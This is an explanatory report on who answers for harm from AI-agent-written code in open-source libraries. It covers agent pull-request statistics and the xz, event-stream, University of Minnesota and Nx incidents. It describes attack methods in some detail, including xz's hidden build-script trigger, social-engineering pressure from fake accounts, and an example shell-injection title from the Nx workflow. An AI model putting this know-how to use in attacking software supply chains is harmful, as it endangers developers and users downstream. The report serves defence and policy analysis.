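# Accountability for harm from agent-written code in widely used software libraries

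## How code enters a shared library and who answers for it

A software library is code that developers publish for other programs to reuse. Developers whose program has to fetch a web page or encrypt a password seldom write that code themselves. They pick a library that does it and list the library as a dependency. Most widely used libraries are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code under a public licence and propose changes to the original. Since 2025, a growing share of these proposals has come from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and submitting code, without a person approving each step.

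A harmful change to a popular library can affect people who have never heard of the library or the person who wrote the change. Whether anyone can identify that person, whether anyone has to remedy the harm, and who pays for it depend on how the change entered the library and what records it left.

### From a pull request to a user's machine

Suppose a contributor to axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web, notices that the library mishandles one kind of redirect and writes a three-line fix. The project keeps its code in a repository on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. The contributor doesn't have permission to change that repository, so they copy it, change the copy and open a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the change into the original. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh,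 2026) explains that this arrangement lowers the barrier to taking part, because strangers can offer code without first having to earn anyone's trust. The contributor decides only what to propose and how to describe it.

A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes to the project or publish its releases, then reviews the pull request. The maintainer reads it, checks the results of the automated tests, may ask for changes, and then either merges the stranger's proposal into the project's code or rejects it. The maintainer can technically merge the code without reading it. A project can set GitHub to require a second person's approval, but a project with only one active maintainer has nobody else to give it.

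Some projects belong to a foundation, a non-profit that typically holds the project's name and pays for shared services. Foundations rarely review individual changes, but they can set rules for all their projects. The Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation have both issued guidance on AI-generated contributions, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares such policies. GitHub has similarly broad power. A rising volume of pull requests has strained some projects, and GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* describes a new setting that lets projects limit how many pull requests certain users can have open at once.

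Merged code reaches users only after a release. A build workflow (a set of automated steps) tests the code, packages it under a new version number and uploads the package to a registry. Registries are public services from which programs download libraries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. The registry is separate from the repository, and the package in the registry may not match the code in the repository.

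An attack on axios itself used that gap. On 31 March 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*, an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two releases that gave the attacker remote control of any computer that installed them. The attacker needed no pull request or reviewer. The previous legitimate version had been published through the project's build workflow on GitHub, but the malicious ones had no matching GitHub release, which Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, suggested as a useful warning sign. npm removed the malicious versions after about three hours. The registry's main power is that it can withdraw a package for everyone at once, though usually only after somebody has noticed a problem.

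The last party is the product maker, the company or person whose program uses the library. Its developers usually list axios with a range of acceptable versions. The next time they build their program, the installer requests a version within that range from npm and may fetch one released an hour ago. The contributor's redirect fix would spread this way, as the malicious releases did, without any decision by the product maker to accept it. Product makers can prevent this. The security training organisation SANS reported that the attack did not affect organisations that had pinned axios to an exact version or those whose build systems blocked the scripts that packages run on installation. However, a program pinned to an exact version also misses the security fixes in new releases.

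According to Datadog Security Labs, axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. The download count overstates the number of users, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. The number of dependent packages is probably a better measure of reach, since many of those packages have dependents of their own. A shop whose website uses a payment library that uses axios, for example, depends on axios indirectly without having chosen it. The attacker also relied on indirect dependencies. The malicious axios releases added a dependency containing the malware, plain-crypto-js, whose name imitates the well-known crypto-js. Developers who installed those releases got plain-crypto-js too.

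### Why nobody has to answer by default

Contributors to open-source projects are usually volunteers with no employment contract and no pay for the code. *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* (Bartsch, Lother and colleagues, 2024) describes how this removes the usual means of holding a developer to account, such as firing them or withholding a bonus. A maintainer can do little more than refuse a contributor's next pull request.

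Contributors may also use pseudonyms. GitHub asks for a working email address but does not require a legal name. Git, the program that records each change, lists the author under whatever name and email address the contributor typed into a settings file. This worked tolerably well for decades, because a contributor with ten years of good patches under a pseudonym has a reputation to lose. In Findy Network's *Autonomous LLMs Compromise Open Source Trust*, a maintainer argues that AI has weakened that restraint. Somebody can open a new account, send in generated code and walk away if a project rejects it, with little effort and almost nothing to lose.

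The MIT License, which covers axios and many other libraries, states that "the software is provided 'as is', without warranty of any kind" and that "in no event shall the authors or copyright holders be liable" for claims or damages arising from the software. Users get the code for free but take on the risk of using it. How far a court would enforce these terms depends on national law. Bartsch and colleagues read them as passing legal responsibility to the organisations that build products from the code, which would do well to check it before use. They also point out that few organisations can do this properly because projects often run to many thousands of lines.

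Making contributors answer for more could discourage them from contributing. Bartsch and colleagues interviewed 26 developers of open-source AI software and found that many already felt responsible for their code, out of personal conviction or because of their standing in a project. Developers who felt a strong sense of responsibility associated it with better code, but the same feeling put developers off contributing. We cannot estimate from 26 interviews how many volunteers would leave if the law made them liable, but the findings make it plausible that some would, and a library whose maintainer has left has nobody to repair it.

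### Three kinds of AI involvement

AI adds two more parties to the path. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its task and access. The AI company develops the model the agent runs on, and is sometimes also the operator. How much either matters depends on how the AI took part.

A person may write code with an editing program that suggests the next few lines. They accept, change or ignore each suggestion, then submit the result under their own name, having seen every line. Accountability works much as it did before these tools, and there is usually no public sign that AI was used.

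*A person submits an agent's work.* The person describes a task, the agent writes the whole change, and the person decides to submit it, perhaps after reading very little of it. The maintainer at Findy Network describes a contributor who used AI tools to write a very good report of a real bug, then proposed a fix of about 300 lines that missed the cause. The correct fix was to add one missing argument on one line.

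*An agent submits on its own.* *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a case in which someone assigned a reported problem to GitHub's Copilot agent, which wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent changed the code and replied. A person chose the task, but nobody had looked at the code before it arrived for review. In more autonomous cases, the agent also picks the project and the problem. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of the AI policies of popular projects, found that most were broadly favourable to AI use but that autonomous agents remained largely forbidden.

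A maintainer often cannot tell whether a pull request contains a developer's own work, an agent's work that the developer read closely, or an agent's work that nobody read. Copilot and Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, act through their own bot accounts. But OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent in the Cursor editor open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains.

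Other traces are inconsistent. A commit, the basic unit of recorded change, can carry a "Co-Authored-By" line that credits a second author. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found such a line in 95.7% of Devin's pull requests, 89.8% of Copilot's and 1.2% of Codex's. Differences this large seem to reflect the tools' default settings rather than separate decisions to disclose. Amplifying's *Languages*, a tracker of agent-marked pull requests, leaves out Google's Gemini CLI and other agents that run in a developer's terminal, because they work under the developer's own identity and leave no public trace.

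### How much agents submit, and how much projects accept

The first large count came from Li and colleagues, whose AIDev dataset holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. According to GitHub's own figures, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents drafted 110 million pull requests on the site in September 2026 alone. That was more than 40% of the total and about six times as many as in March, when their share was 17%. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, calls these figures a minimum because they cover only agents that GitHub could detect. However, GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, and much of this work will never reach a shared library.

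Merge rates vary widely with the sample. Yu and colleagues studied a later release of AIDev, with 71,677 pull requests from December 2024 to October 2025, and found that projects had merged 67.6% of them. The rate was 82.9% for Codex and 50.8% for Copilot, but the two aren't directly comparable. According to LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, which tracks public pull requests, Codex opens one only after a person has approved the work, whereas Copilot opens a draft with no prior approval. Because people discard Codex's failures before they can be counted, its higher merge rate doesn't show that it writes much better code.

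Popular repositories matter most here because other programs are more likely to depend on them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied 489 Python repositories with more than 100 stars (users' public bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and found that maintainers had merged 7,293 of 9,428 closed agent pull requests, or 77%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used a threshold of 500 stars, covered all languages, and found that maintainers had merged 6,774 of 11,048, or 61%.

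Pull request records often don't show whether anyone read an agent's code before it was merged. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 24.2% of agent pull requests received a formal review, and 39.7% received a review or comment from any account other than the author's. These figures cover AIDev's set of repositories with more than 100 stars, which ends in July 2025. A maintainer may have read the rest and merged or closed them without comment, but for those that were merged, the only record of approval is the name of the account that merged them.

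*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects already receiving agents' pull requests, the share of those requests that went without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. It counts differently from the earlier study, averaging across repositories so that the largest do not dominate. Still, missing review no longer appears to be a problem specific to agents. The data end before the sixfold growth in volume between March and September, so it is unclear whether reviewers have kept up. Agents' pull requests are also more likely to touch several files (about 87% do, against 79% of others, by the figures in Rojas), which gives reviewers more to read.

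None of this depends on agents writing worse code than people. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate, though most differences were not statistically significant. But a similar rate across far more changes still produces more bugs, and for many of them there will be no record of whether a person ever understood the code.

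### Tracing, answering and paying

"Accountability" covers three separate things, and an incident can have any one of them without the others.

The first is tracing, the ability to establish who acted. An account name is a start, but the account may be pseudonymous, run by a bot or stolen.

When code in a shared library causes harm, somebody has to explain and repair it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how projects govern AI contributions, describes this kind of accountability as answering for the code and taking ownership of it in review, which it distinguishes from blame. One project it covers, the database tool CloudNativePG, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. This rule works without anyone's legal name as long as the contributor keeps replying, but it doesn't help users who have already lost data.

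The third is paying for harm. The victim bears the cost unless someone else does. Liability, a legal duty to compensate, can shift that cost to someone else, and the "as is" clause is meant to keep it from falling on the code's authors.

Four questions separate these in any particular case: who wrote the code, who approved it, what record shows this, and who was harmed. In the axios attack, an attacker wrote the malicious code. Nobody else approved it, because controlling one maintainer's publishing rights was enough to release it. The registry's record named that maintainer, who had not published it, and the missing GitHub release was the public sign that something was wrong. The first people harmed were people who installed the package in those three hours, and SANS expected some of them to need weeks to work out the damage.

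Many of the worst failures in shared libraries are accidental. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, an Apache library that programs use to keep logs, exposed systems around the world to attack. Its developers meant no harm, but attackers later found a way to abuse a feature they had built. After an accident the record is usually accurate, so it is fairly easy to trace who wrote the code, and the argument is about who repairs the damage and who pays. Somebody acting with malice has every reason to falsify the record, and investigators may get no further than a stolen or fake account. An incident can also involve both accident and malice, when an outsider who wrote none of the library finds a careless mistake and exploits it on purpose. If an agent made the mistake, its operator and the maintainer who merged the code may both be easy to find, though possibly neither knew about the flaw.

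## The xz backdoor and two earlier abuses of maintainers' trust

On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, told a public security mailing list that he had found a backdoor (a hidden way into other people's machines) in the compression library xz. One of xz's two maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, had put it there after more than two years of useful work on the project.

As far as anyone knows, no AI agent took part in the xz attack. Agents also played no part in two earlier cases: the theft of cryptocurrency through the JavaScript library event-stream in 2018, and an experiment that University of Minnesota researchers ran on the Linux kernel's reviewers in 2020. But these cases show where projects already had trouble deciding which people to trust, before they also had to decide what to accept from agents.

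### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and he maintained the xz software almost alone for years. Linux distributions, which bundle the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs, rely heavily on xz. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two of the largest distributions, used it.

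*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the campaign from public emails and commits. It dates Jia Tan's first patch, which added a small settings file for text editors, to 29 October 2021. Further harmless patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022. Jia Tan had also worked on another compression project, libarchive, in 2021, where they replaced a text-printing function with a less safe one. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor*, quoting Ars Technica, calls that change suspicious in retrospect, but nobody noticed it at the time.

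In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that Collin had not merged one of Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him in private and might take on a bigger role. The complaints got sharper in June, when Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's health but that the community wanted more, and suggested that Collin hand one version of xz to somebody else.

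By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. The people pressing Collin used email addresses that mostly appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and they never wrote to the xz list again. Cox infers that somebody probably invented them to push Collin into sharing control, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits as well.

Collin handed over control gradually. He added Jia Tan to the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022 and to its address for bug reports in November. Jia Tan had commit access by 30 December, when they merged a batch of commits directly, and they published their first release on 18 March 2023.

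Some of what Jia Tan did next looks like preparation. Two days after that release, they redirected bug reports to themselves from oss-fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source code with random inputs. In June a contributor called Hans Jansen, otherwise unknown on the internet, offered a change that let the library pick the fastest version of a function as a program starts. Collin reworked the change and Jia Tan merged it. The change also provided the hook that the backdoor later used. In July Jia Tan turned that feature off in oss-fuzz's tests, saying it conflicted with another tool. Cox acknowledges that either change could have been innocent by itself, which is largely why neither exposed the plan.

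### Code that was missing from the repository

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan committed new test files, two of which contained most of the backdoor in disguised form. A compression library needs many test files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it handles bad input, and nobody can read them as text. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation included a note that many of these files had no better "source code" than themselves. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, noted that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used the two files.

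The test files did nothing without a trigger. Jia Tan supplied it the next day in the release archive for 5.6.0, the bundle of files that distributions download to build their own xz package. One build script in the archive had extra lines that were not in the public repository. When a distribution built the package, those lines read the first test file, swapped some of its characters, decompressed it into a short script and ran it. That script unpacked a longer one from the second test file. The longer script continued only on 64-bit Linux for Intel-type processors, with the usual compiler, during the build of a Debian or Red Hat-style package. It then inserted the backdoor into liblzma, the part of xz that other programs load.

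The backdoor targeted sshd, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. It does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify it to work with systemd, which manages a machine's services. Systemd's library loaded liblzma. On those systems, the backdoor replaced the function that sshd calls to check a login key, so the attacker could run any command on the server without logging in.

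Collin confirms in *xz backdoor*, his own page on the incident, that the trigger was never in the repository, so reviewers could not have found it there. Somebody could have found it by comparing the archive with the repository, but archives for projects of this type normally contain build scripts that the repository lacks, so an extra one was no cause for alarm. A packager would have had to compare that particular script with its standard version to see the problem.

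The release also came from someone authorized to make it. Jia Tan created the archives and signed them with their own key, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. xz did not require a second person to approve a release, as *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out.

In early March, automated tests on Red Hat's distributions began to show memory errors at exactly the point where the backdoor hooked in. Jia Tan first committed a supposed fix unrelated to the cause. They then replaced the two test files, saying that they had made the originals with random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. The new files contained the real fix, and version 5.6.1, published on 9 March, carried the repaired backdoor.

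### Discovery, and the search for Jia Tan

Freund came across the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins used a lot of processor time on machines running Debian's development version. In the comparison he published, a rejected login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 without it. He had also seen the memory errors. At first he suspected Debian's packaging, but then he found the same code in the archives that the project itself had released. He considered that somebody might have broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had been discussing the "fixes" on various mailing lists for weeks.

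The attacker may have been in a hurry by then. On 29 February a developer had proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, apparently just to slim it down, and systemd merged such a change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would no longer be able to reach sshd. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new xz into Fedora 40. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian for version 5.6.1, and several more previously unknown accounts supported the request. On 28 March, the day Freund privately warned Debian, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take it as well.

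By then, the backdoored versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, the beta of Fedora 40, and Rawhide, Fedora's development version. Linux Compatible also lists security notices from Kali, Arch and Gentoo, although Arch and Gentoo do not modify sshd in the way the attack required. Freund described the affected versions as mostly pre-releases. Ordinary servers, which usually run a distribution's stable version, were largely unaffected.

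Nobody has reported a break-in through the backdoor, so the only known harm is the work of cleaning up. Red Hat said there was no evidence of further tampering on affected systems, but it reinstalled or rebuilt all its machines that had run the affected Fedora versions. Debian stopped building packages while it rebuilt its build machines. Collin had to audit the project's history, move its website back under his control and publish a clean release, which came out on 29 May. GitHub had suspended his account along with Jia Tan's, and restored his on 2 April. It also closed the project's open pull requests and recorded Collin as having closed them.

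Jia Tan remains unidentified. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the attack that was last updated in July 2026, argues that the operator may never be found. Several people tried to infer a location from the time zones and working hours in the commits, but Openwall (2024), which hosts the mailing list that Freund wrote to, pointed out that anyone can fake a time zone. The xz record was accurate about the account, the key and the date of nearly every step, unlike the axios record, which named the owner of a stolen account, but it still did not reveal who was behind the Jia Tan account.

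### The package that its author had outgrown

event-stream, a JavaScript library for handling streams of data, fell to a much quicker attack. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had made his last significant contribution in 2014, according to *stamping on eventstream*, an analysis of the incident, and since then had only merged other people's changes. Almost 4,000 packages still used it, directly or through another package.

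On 5 August 2018 somebody published flatmap-stream, a small and apparently harmless package. A GitHub user named right9ctrl then offered to help Tarr with event-stream. Snyk's *A post mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* reports that Tarr accepted, gave right9ctrl full publishing rights on npm, and later confirmed that he no longer had any himself. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* adds that right9ctrl first earned some trust with a series of meaningful contributions. On 9 September, according to npm, right9ctrl released event-stream 3.3.6, which added flatmap-stream as a dependency.

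The malicious code was in version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream, encrypted inside a file that looked like test data. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code tried to decrypt itself using the description of whatever program had loaded it. Only the description of Copay, an app for storing Bitcoin, worked. When Copay's developers built a release, the code inserted itself into the app. On a customer's device, it checked the account's balance and sent the private keys to the attacker's server if the balance was more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

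Developers of other programs saw no effect, which helps explain why the package stayed up for eleven weeks. Its discovery began in October, when a developer looked into an odd warning message from another tool. npm learned of the malicious code on 26 November, removed the package and took control of event-stream. Copay first said that no public version of its app contained the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did. The people at risk were customers with a great deal of Bitcoin who had chosen a wallet app and had probably never heard of event-stream.

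The thief was known only by account names, but Tarr used his own name, so people questioned him, above all about why he had given a popular package to a stranger. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) replied that he had written the library for fun while learning, had long since moved on, and got "literally nothing" from maintaining it. He added that npm developers normally shared publishing rights with people who offered to help, and that he had done so before without trouble. He compared owning a package to owning property that you can give away but not sell or rent, and that you are responsible for while you own it.

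This seems a fair defence of the handover, at least by the customs of the time, but it leaves out the users. Their installers accepted right9ctrl's release as they had accepted Tarr's, and no developer who depended on event-stream had to agree to the change of publisher. Tarr could instead have marked the package as abandoned. Thousands of packages would then have relied on unmaintained code, but their developers would at least have known that nobody was maintaining it.

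### The University of Minnesota's false patches

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, studied how easily someone could slip a flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of every Linux system. They described their method as sending "hypocrite commits", patches that appear to fix a minor bug but introduce a more serious one. According to a message summarising their account, which Brauner (2021) quoted on the kernel mailing list, they found three real but harmless bugs, submitted faulty fixes, waited for a favourable reply, and then admitted the fault and supplied a correct fix. They did not ask the kernel's maintainers for consent.

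The fullest account is the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). In August 2020 the researchers sent five patches under two false names, "James Bond" and "George Acosta". They later said that one was an ordinary fix sent under a false name by mistake. Another was meant to be flawed but turned out to be correct, because the researchers had misunderstood the code, and a maintainer accepted it. Reviewers rejected the remaining three. In one of these threads, a maintainer who thought he was dealing with a beginner took the time to explain how to do the job properly and got no answer. The board found this especially hurtful coming from an educational institution.

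The board concluded that review had worked as intended. The Linux news site LWN, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, reported a slightly weaker result. Maintainers accepted none of the three faulty patches, but the planted bug was not always the reason. Three patches are too few to show how often a careful attacker would succeed.

The false names also broke a rule. Every kernel contributor must sign off each patch under the Developer Certificate of Origin, which declares that they have the right to submit the code, and the researchers signed as people who did not exist. The kernel project allows rare exceptions for contributors who need to conceal their names, but only if some maintainers know who they are. Maintainers later asked for the one accepted patch to be removed because it was signed with a false name, although the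 code was sound.

The researchers published the paper in November 2020, and a leading security conference accepted it. Other researchers objected to its ethics almost at once. The university's ethics board apparently gave the work an exemption in December, after the experiment was over. The dispute then subsided until 6 April 2021, when a member of the same research group submitted a new batch of poor patches to the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the kernel's stable releases, assumed they were like the patches in the experiment. "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches," he wrote, as Sophos reported. On 20 April he asked maintainers to reject everything from the university, and the next day he proposed undoing a large number of patches that had already been accepted.

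His suspicion was reasonable, but wrong. The April patches came from a different project, and their author had sent them in good faith. The advisory board still had to check everything that the university's researchers had contributed, which came to 435 commits:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted | 25 |
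| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Only one of these commits came from the hypocrite study, and it was the valid one. So about one in seven of the university's honest contributions had been faulty and had still passed review. Cook (2021), who sent out the board's report, later agreed that a message describing the university's patches in general as made in "bad faith" should have distinguished deliberate flaws from honest mistakes. During the audit, nobody could tell the two apart by looking at the code.

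The maintainers at least had someone to question. The Linux Foundation wrote to the university on 23 April. The researchers apologised publicly the next day, withdrew the paper on 26 April and on 27 April published the details of what they had done. On 9 May the university confirmed the board's findings and corrected the audit by naming a visiting student whose private email address the board had missed. The university also said that all four study patches had stopped at the review stage, but the board's account of the accepted patch contradicts this.

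This happened because the researchers had put their names and their employer's on a paper. If only "James Bond" had been banned, they would have lost a free email address. Banning the university affected everyone there who wanted to work on the kernel, including people whose patches were fine, and so gave its management a reason to act. That does not settle whether the ban was fair. One reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) objected that Kroah-Hartman had acted alone and had given other maintainers extra work. Another thought the researchers should compensate the reviewers for their time. According to a further comment, the board's report thanked 85 developers for the re-review. The board's main demand was that the university have an experienced developer check patches before sending them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN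 Scandal* quotes the board as saying that the university's patches would meet "a chilly reception" until then.

In May 2021, a reader in the same LWN discussion pointed out that the patches could as easily have come from someone who never confessed, perhaps an undercover intelligence agent, and that probably nobody would ever have spotted them. Jia Tan submitted a first patch to xz five months later.

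### How much a long record proves

After such incidents, people often advise maintainers to give rights only to those with a long history of good contributions. Following this advice would probably have stopped right9ctrl, who had at most a short record on event-stream.

Jia Tan worked on xz for 14 months before getting the right to merge code and for almost 28 before planting the backdoor. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches under that name across several projects, and *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of the contributions to xz are still in its code. Requiring two years of sound work before granting merge rights would therefore not have kept Jia Tan out. A five-year requirement would have left Lasse Collin, xz's maintainer, with almost nobody to hand the project over to.

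The advice relies on contributors having something to lose. It works for people who mean to go on contributing, because a ruined reputation would take them years to replace. Whoever ran Jia Tan seems to have built a reputation in order to use it up on one attack. For such an attacker, a longer wait only means more work. That might put off a thief who is after Bitcoin and has easier targets, but it is unlikely to put off an attacker for whom access to servers around the world is worth several years' effort. The effort required is also falling now that AI agents can build up a record of small fixes much faster than a person can.

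A long record is still good evidence of competence. It also shows how someone behaved when they had little to gain from cheating, but their incentives change once they can publish releases alone. The reviewers in the Minnesota case had no record by which to judge "James Bond" and "George Acosta", and they kept the faulty patches out by reading the code. In the xz and event-stream cases, the attackers had earned enough trust to publish releases that nobody else had to read.

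Researchers have suggested looking for warning signs in how people behave, instead of counting years. *Beneath the Mask* observes that much of the manipulation took place on GitHub and in the project's own records, and that nobody had yet tried to detect such behaviour automatically. New accounts that appear only to demand a change of maintainer would be an obvious sign, but a detector would probably raise many false alarms, because genuine users are often impatient too and many write to a project only once.

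Some companies try not to rely on trust at all. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) summarises an industry meeting in March 2025 at which several participants said they treat every commit as possibly malicious. The policy is sensible for those who can afford the reviewers, but Collin could not. Reviewing every commit would also have missed the lines that activated the xz backdoor, because they were never in a commit.

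Knowing who contributors are would help more with tracing. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting in July 2025 said it mattered to them to identify the people behind the software they use. But the kernel already required real names in 2020, and contributions under two invented names still reached review, and one under one of those names was accepted into the kernel. To do better, a project would have to check identity documents. Few volunteers are equipped to do that, and a well-resourced attacker could probably forge the documents.

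### Paying maintainers, adding a second person and rebuilding from source

Both Collin and Tarr were unpaid and had more work than they wanted, and each attacker gained access by offering to do some of it. In his statement, Tarr proposed that users either pay maintainers or help maintain the libraries they depend on. He preferred the second option, but that is also what right9ctrl and Jia Tan appeared to be doing.

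Money has a better chance of reducing the pressure. A maintainer with a salary can more easily tell someone like Jigar Kumar to wait, and can take the time to choose a successor carefully. Participants at the March 2025 meeting also wanted more economic support for maintainers, to prevent another attack like the one on xz. Mastronardi argues that large companies fund prominent projects such as the Linux kernel, while a few volunteers maintain many of the small libraries that everything else needs. Donations are an uncertain substitute for wages. Collin opened an account for them in January 2025, but Finnish law on collecting money bars him from accepting any from Finns or residents of Finland. Pay also would not have cured his illness or enabled him to see through a helper as good as Jia Tan.

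Another proposal is that no single person should be able to publish a release. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* argues for replacing trust in one maintainer with review by several parties. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* considers a rule under which two of three authorised people must sign each release. It tested the signing scheme in simulations but only discusses, without testing, how it might have worked for xz. It also acknowledges that the scheme offers no protection if all the insiders collude.

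xz had only two maintainers, so the second signature would have had to be Collin's. It is doubtful whether he would have caught the extra lines. On 28 February 2024 a commit disabled one of xz's security features by means of a tiny typing error in a test program, and the record lists Collin as the person who committed it. Cox thinks he probably missed the error, though Jia Tan may have forged the entry. If Collin did miss it in a short change, he could have missed a few lines in a long build script too. A rule requiring two signatures would help most if the second person rebuilt the archive from the repository and compared the two, and a project with one tired maintainer may not have a second person at all. An attacker who could invent several impatient users might also, given time, invent another maintainer.

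Computers can do the comparing more reliably. A package is reproducible if anyone who builds it from the same source in the same environment gets a bit-for-bit identical result. In May, Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now blocks new packages from the testing branch if they aren't reproducible, and existing packages if they used to be reproducible but no longer are. In a follow-up for the release team, Gevers (2026) said there would be exceptions and hoped that their number would fall.

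Reproducibility in this basic sense would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Debian built its package from Jia Tan's archive, and anyone who rebuilt it from the same archive would have got the same backdoor. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) therefore proposes building the package from both the maintainer's archive and one obtained independently, then checking that the results match. The source archives that GitHub generates from the repository could have been used for the second build, since Freund found that they lacked the extra lines. The two builds of xz would have differed, and the difference would have needed an explanation.

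Some distributions went further and stopped using the maintainer's archive. Arch switched xz to a build from the repository on 28 March 2024, the day before Freund's public warning, and the operating system Haiku followed two days later. Signed attestations of how a release was produced, discussed in a later section, also address differences between archive and repository. All of these measures would force an attacker to put the trigger in the repository, where reviewers might see it. If they missed it, the two builds would match and both would contain the backdoor.

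## Nx in August 2025: an agent-written workflow is merged and exploited

Nx is an open-source tool for building and testing large JavaScript and TypeScript projects, which list it as a dependency as they would any library. A company of the same name maintains it. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm that stole passwords and keys from developers who installed them. The attacker got in through a build workflow that the Nx team had merged five days earlier and that Anthropic's Claude Code had probably written.

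The flaw was in that workflow, which checked the titles of pull requests, and not in Nx's own code. The workflow was not part of the package users installed, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading the package.

### How a title became a command

GitHub runs build workflows through a service called GitHub Actions. The new workflow checked whether each pull request's title followed Nx's format and printed the title. According to Nx's security advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MAL 2025 41440*, the workflow inserted the title directly into a shell command, a line of text that the computer executes. If somebody opened a pull request titled `$(echo "You've been compromised")`, the computer would run the part in brackets, and an attacker could put any command there.

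Workflows that respond to strangers' pull requests normally run with few permissions. This one used a trigger called pull_request_target, which gives a workflow the project's own permissions, and GitHub's documentation warns of the danger. In Nx's post-mortem, *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner identifies two other settings that the attack needed. The repository let every workflow change its contents, because that was GitHub's original default. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but did not change existing ones. Nx had also set up its publishing workflow so that team members could start it by hand, which let a program with the right access start it too.

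On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title. The commands obtained a temporary GitHub token (a password for programs) and used it to start the publishing workflow with a script that the attacker had altered. That workflow had access to the token Nx used to publish to npm, and the altered script sent the npm token to the attacker's server. The attacker then deleted what traces they could, and Nx later reconstructed the events from GitHub's audit logs. Nx had protected its main branch, so the attacker could not have used the temporary token to change the code there directly, but the npm token allowed them to publish packages without changing that code.

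### Why the fix on the main branch failed

By then Nx had known about the flaw in the workflow for two days. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had described it on X about six hours after the merge. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour, after what the advisory calls "a cursory review". The team understood that outsiders could run commands but did not see how they could reach any secrets, since the title check had access to none.

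A GitHub project usually has several branches, which are parallel versions of its code, such as one for each release that still gets fixes. Whoever opens a pull request chooses which branch it targets. With pull_request_target, GitHub ran that branch's version of the workflow, regardless of what was on the main branch. Nx believes the attacker targeted an outdated branch that still had the flawed workflow. GitHub Security Lab checked the repository after the attack and found the workflow on two branches, one for the 21.4 releases and one for the website. Nx reproduced the attack on 27 August and then updated all its old branches.

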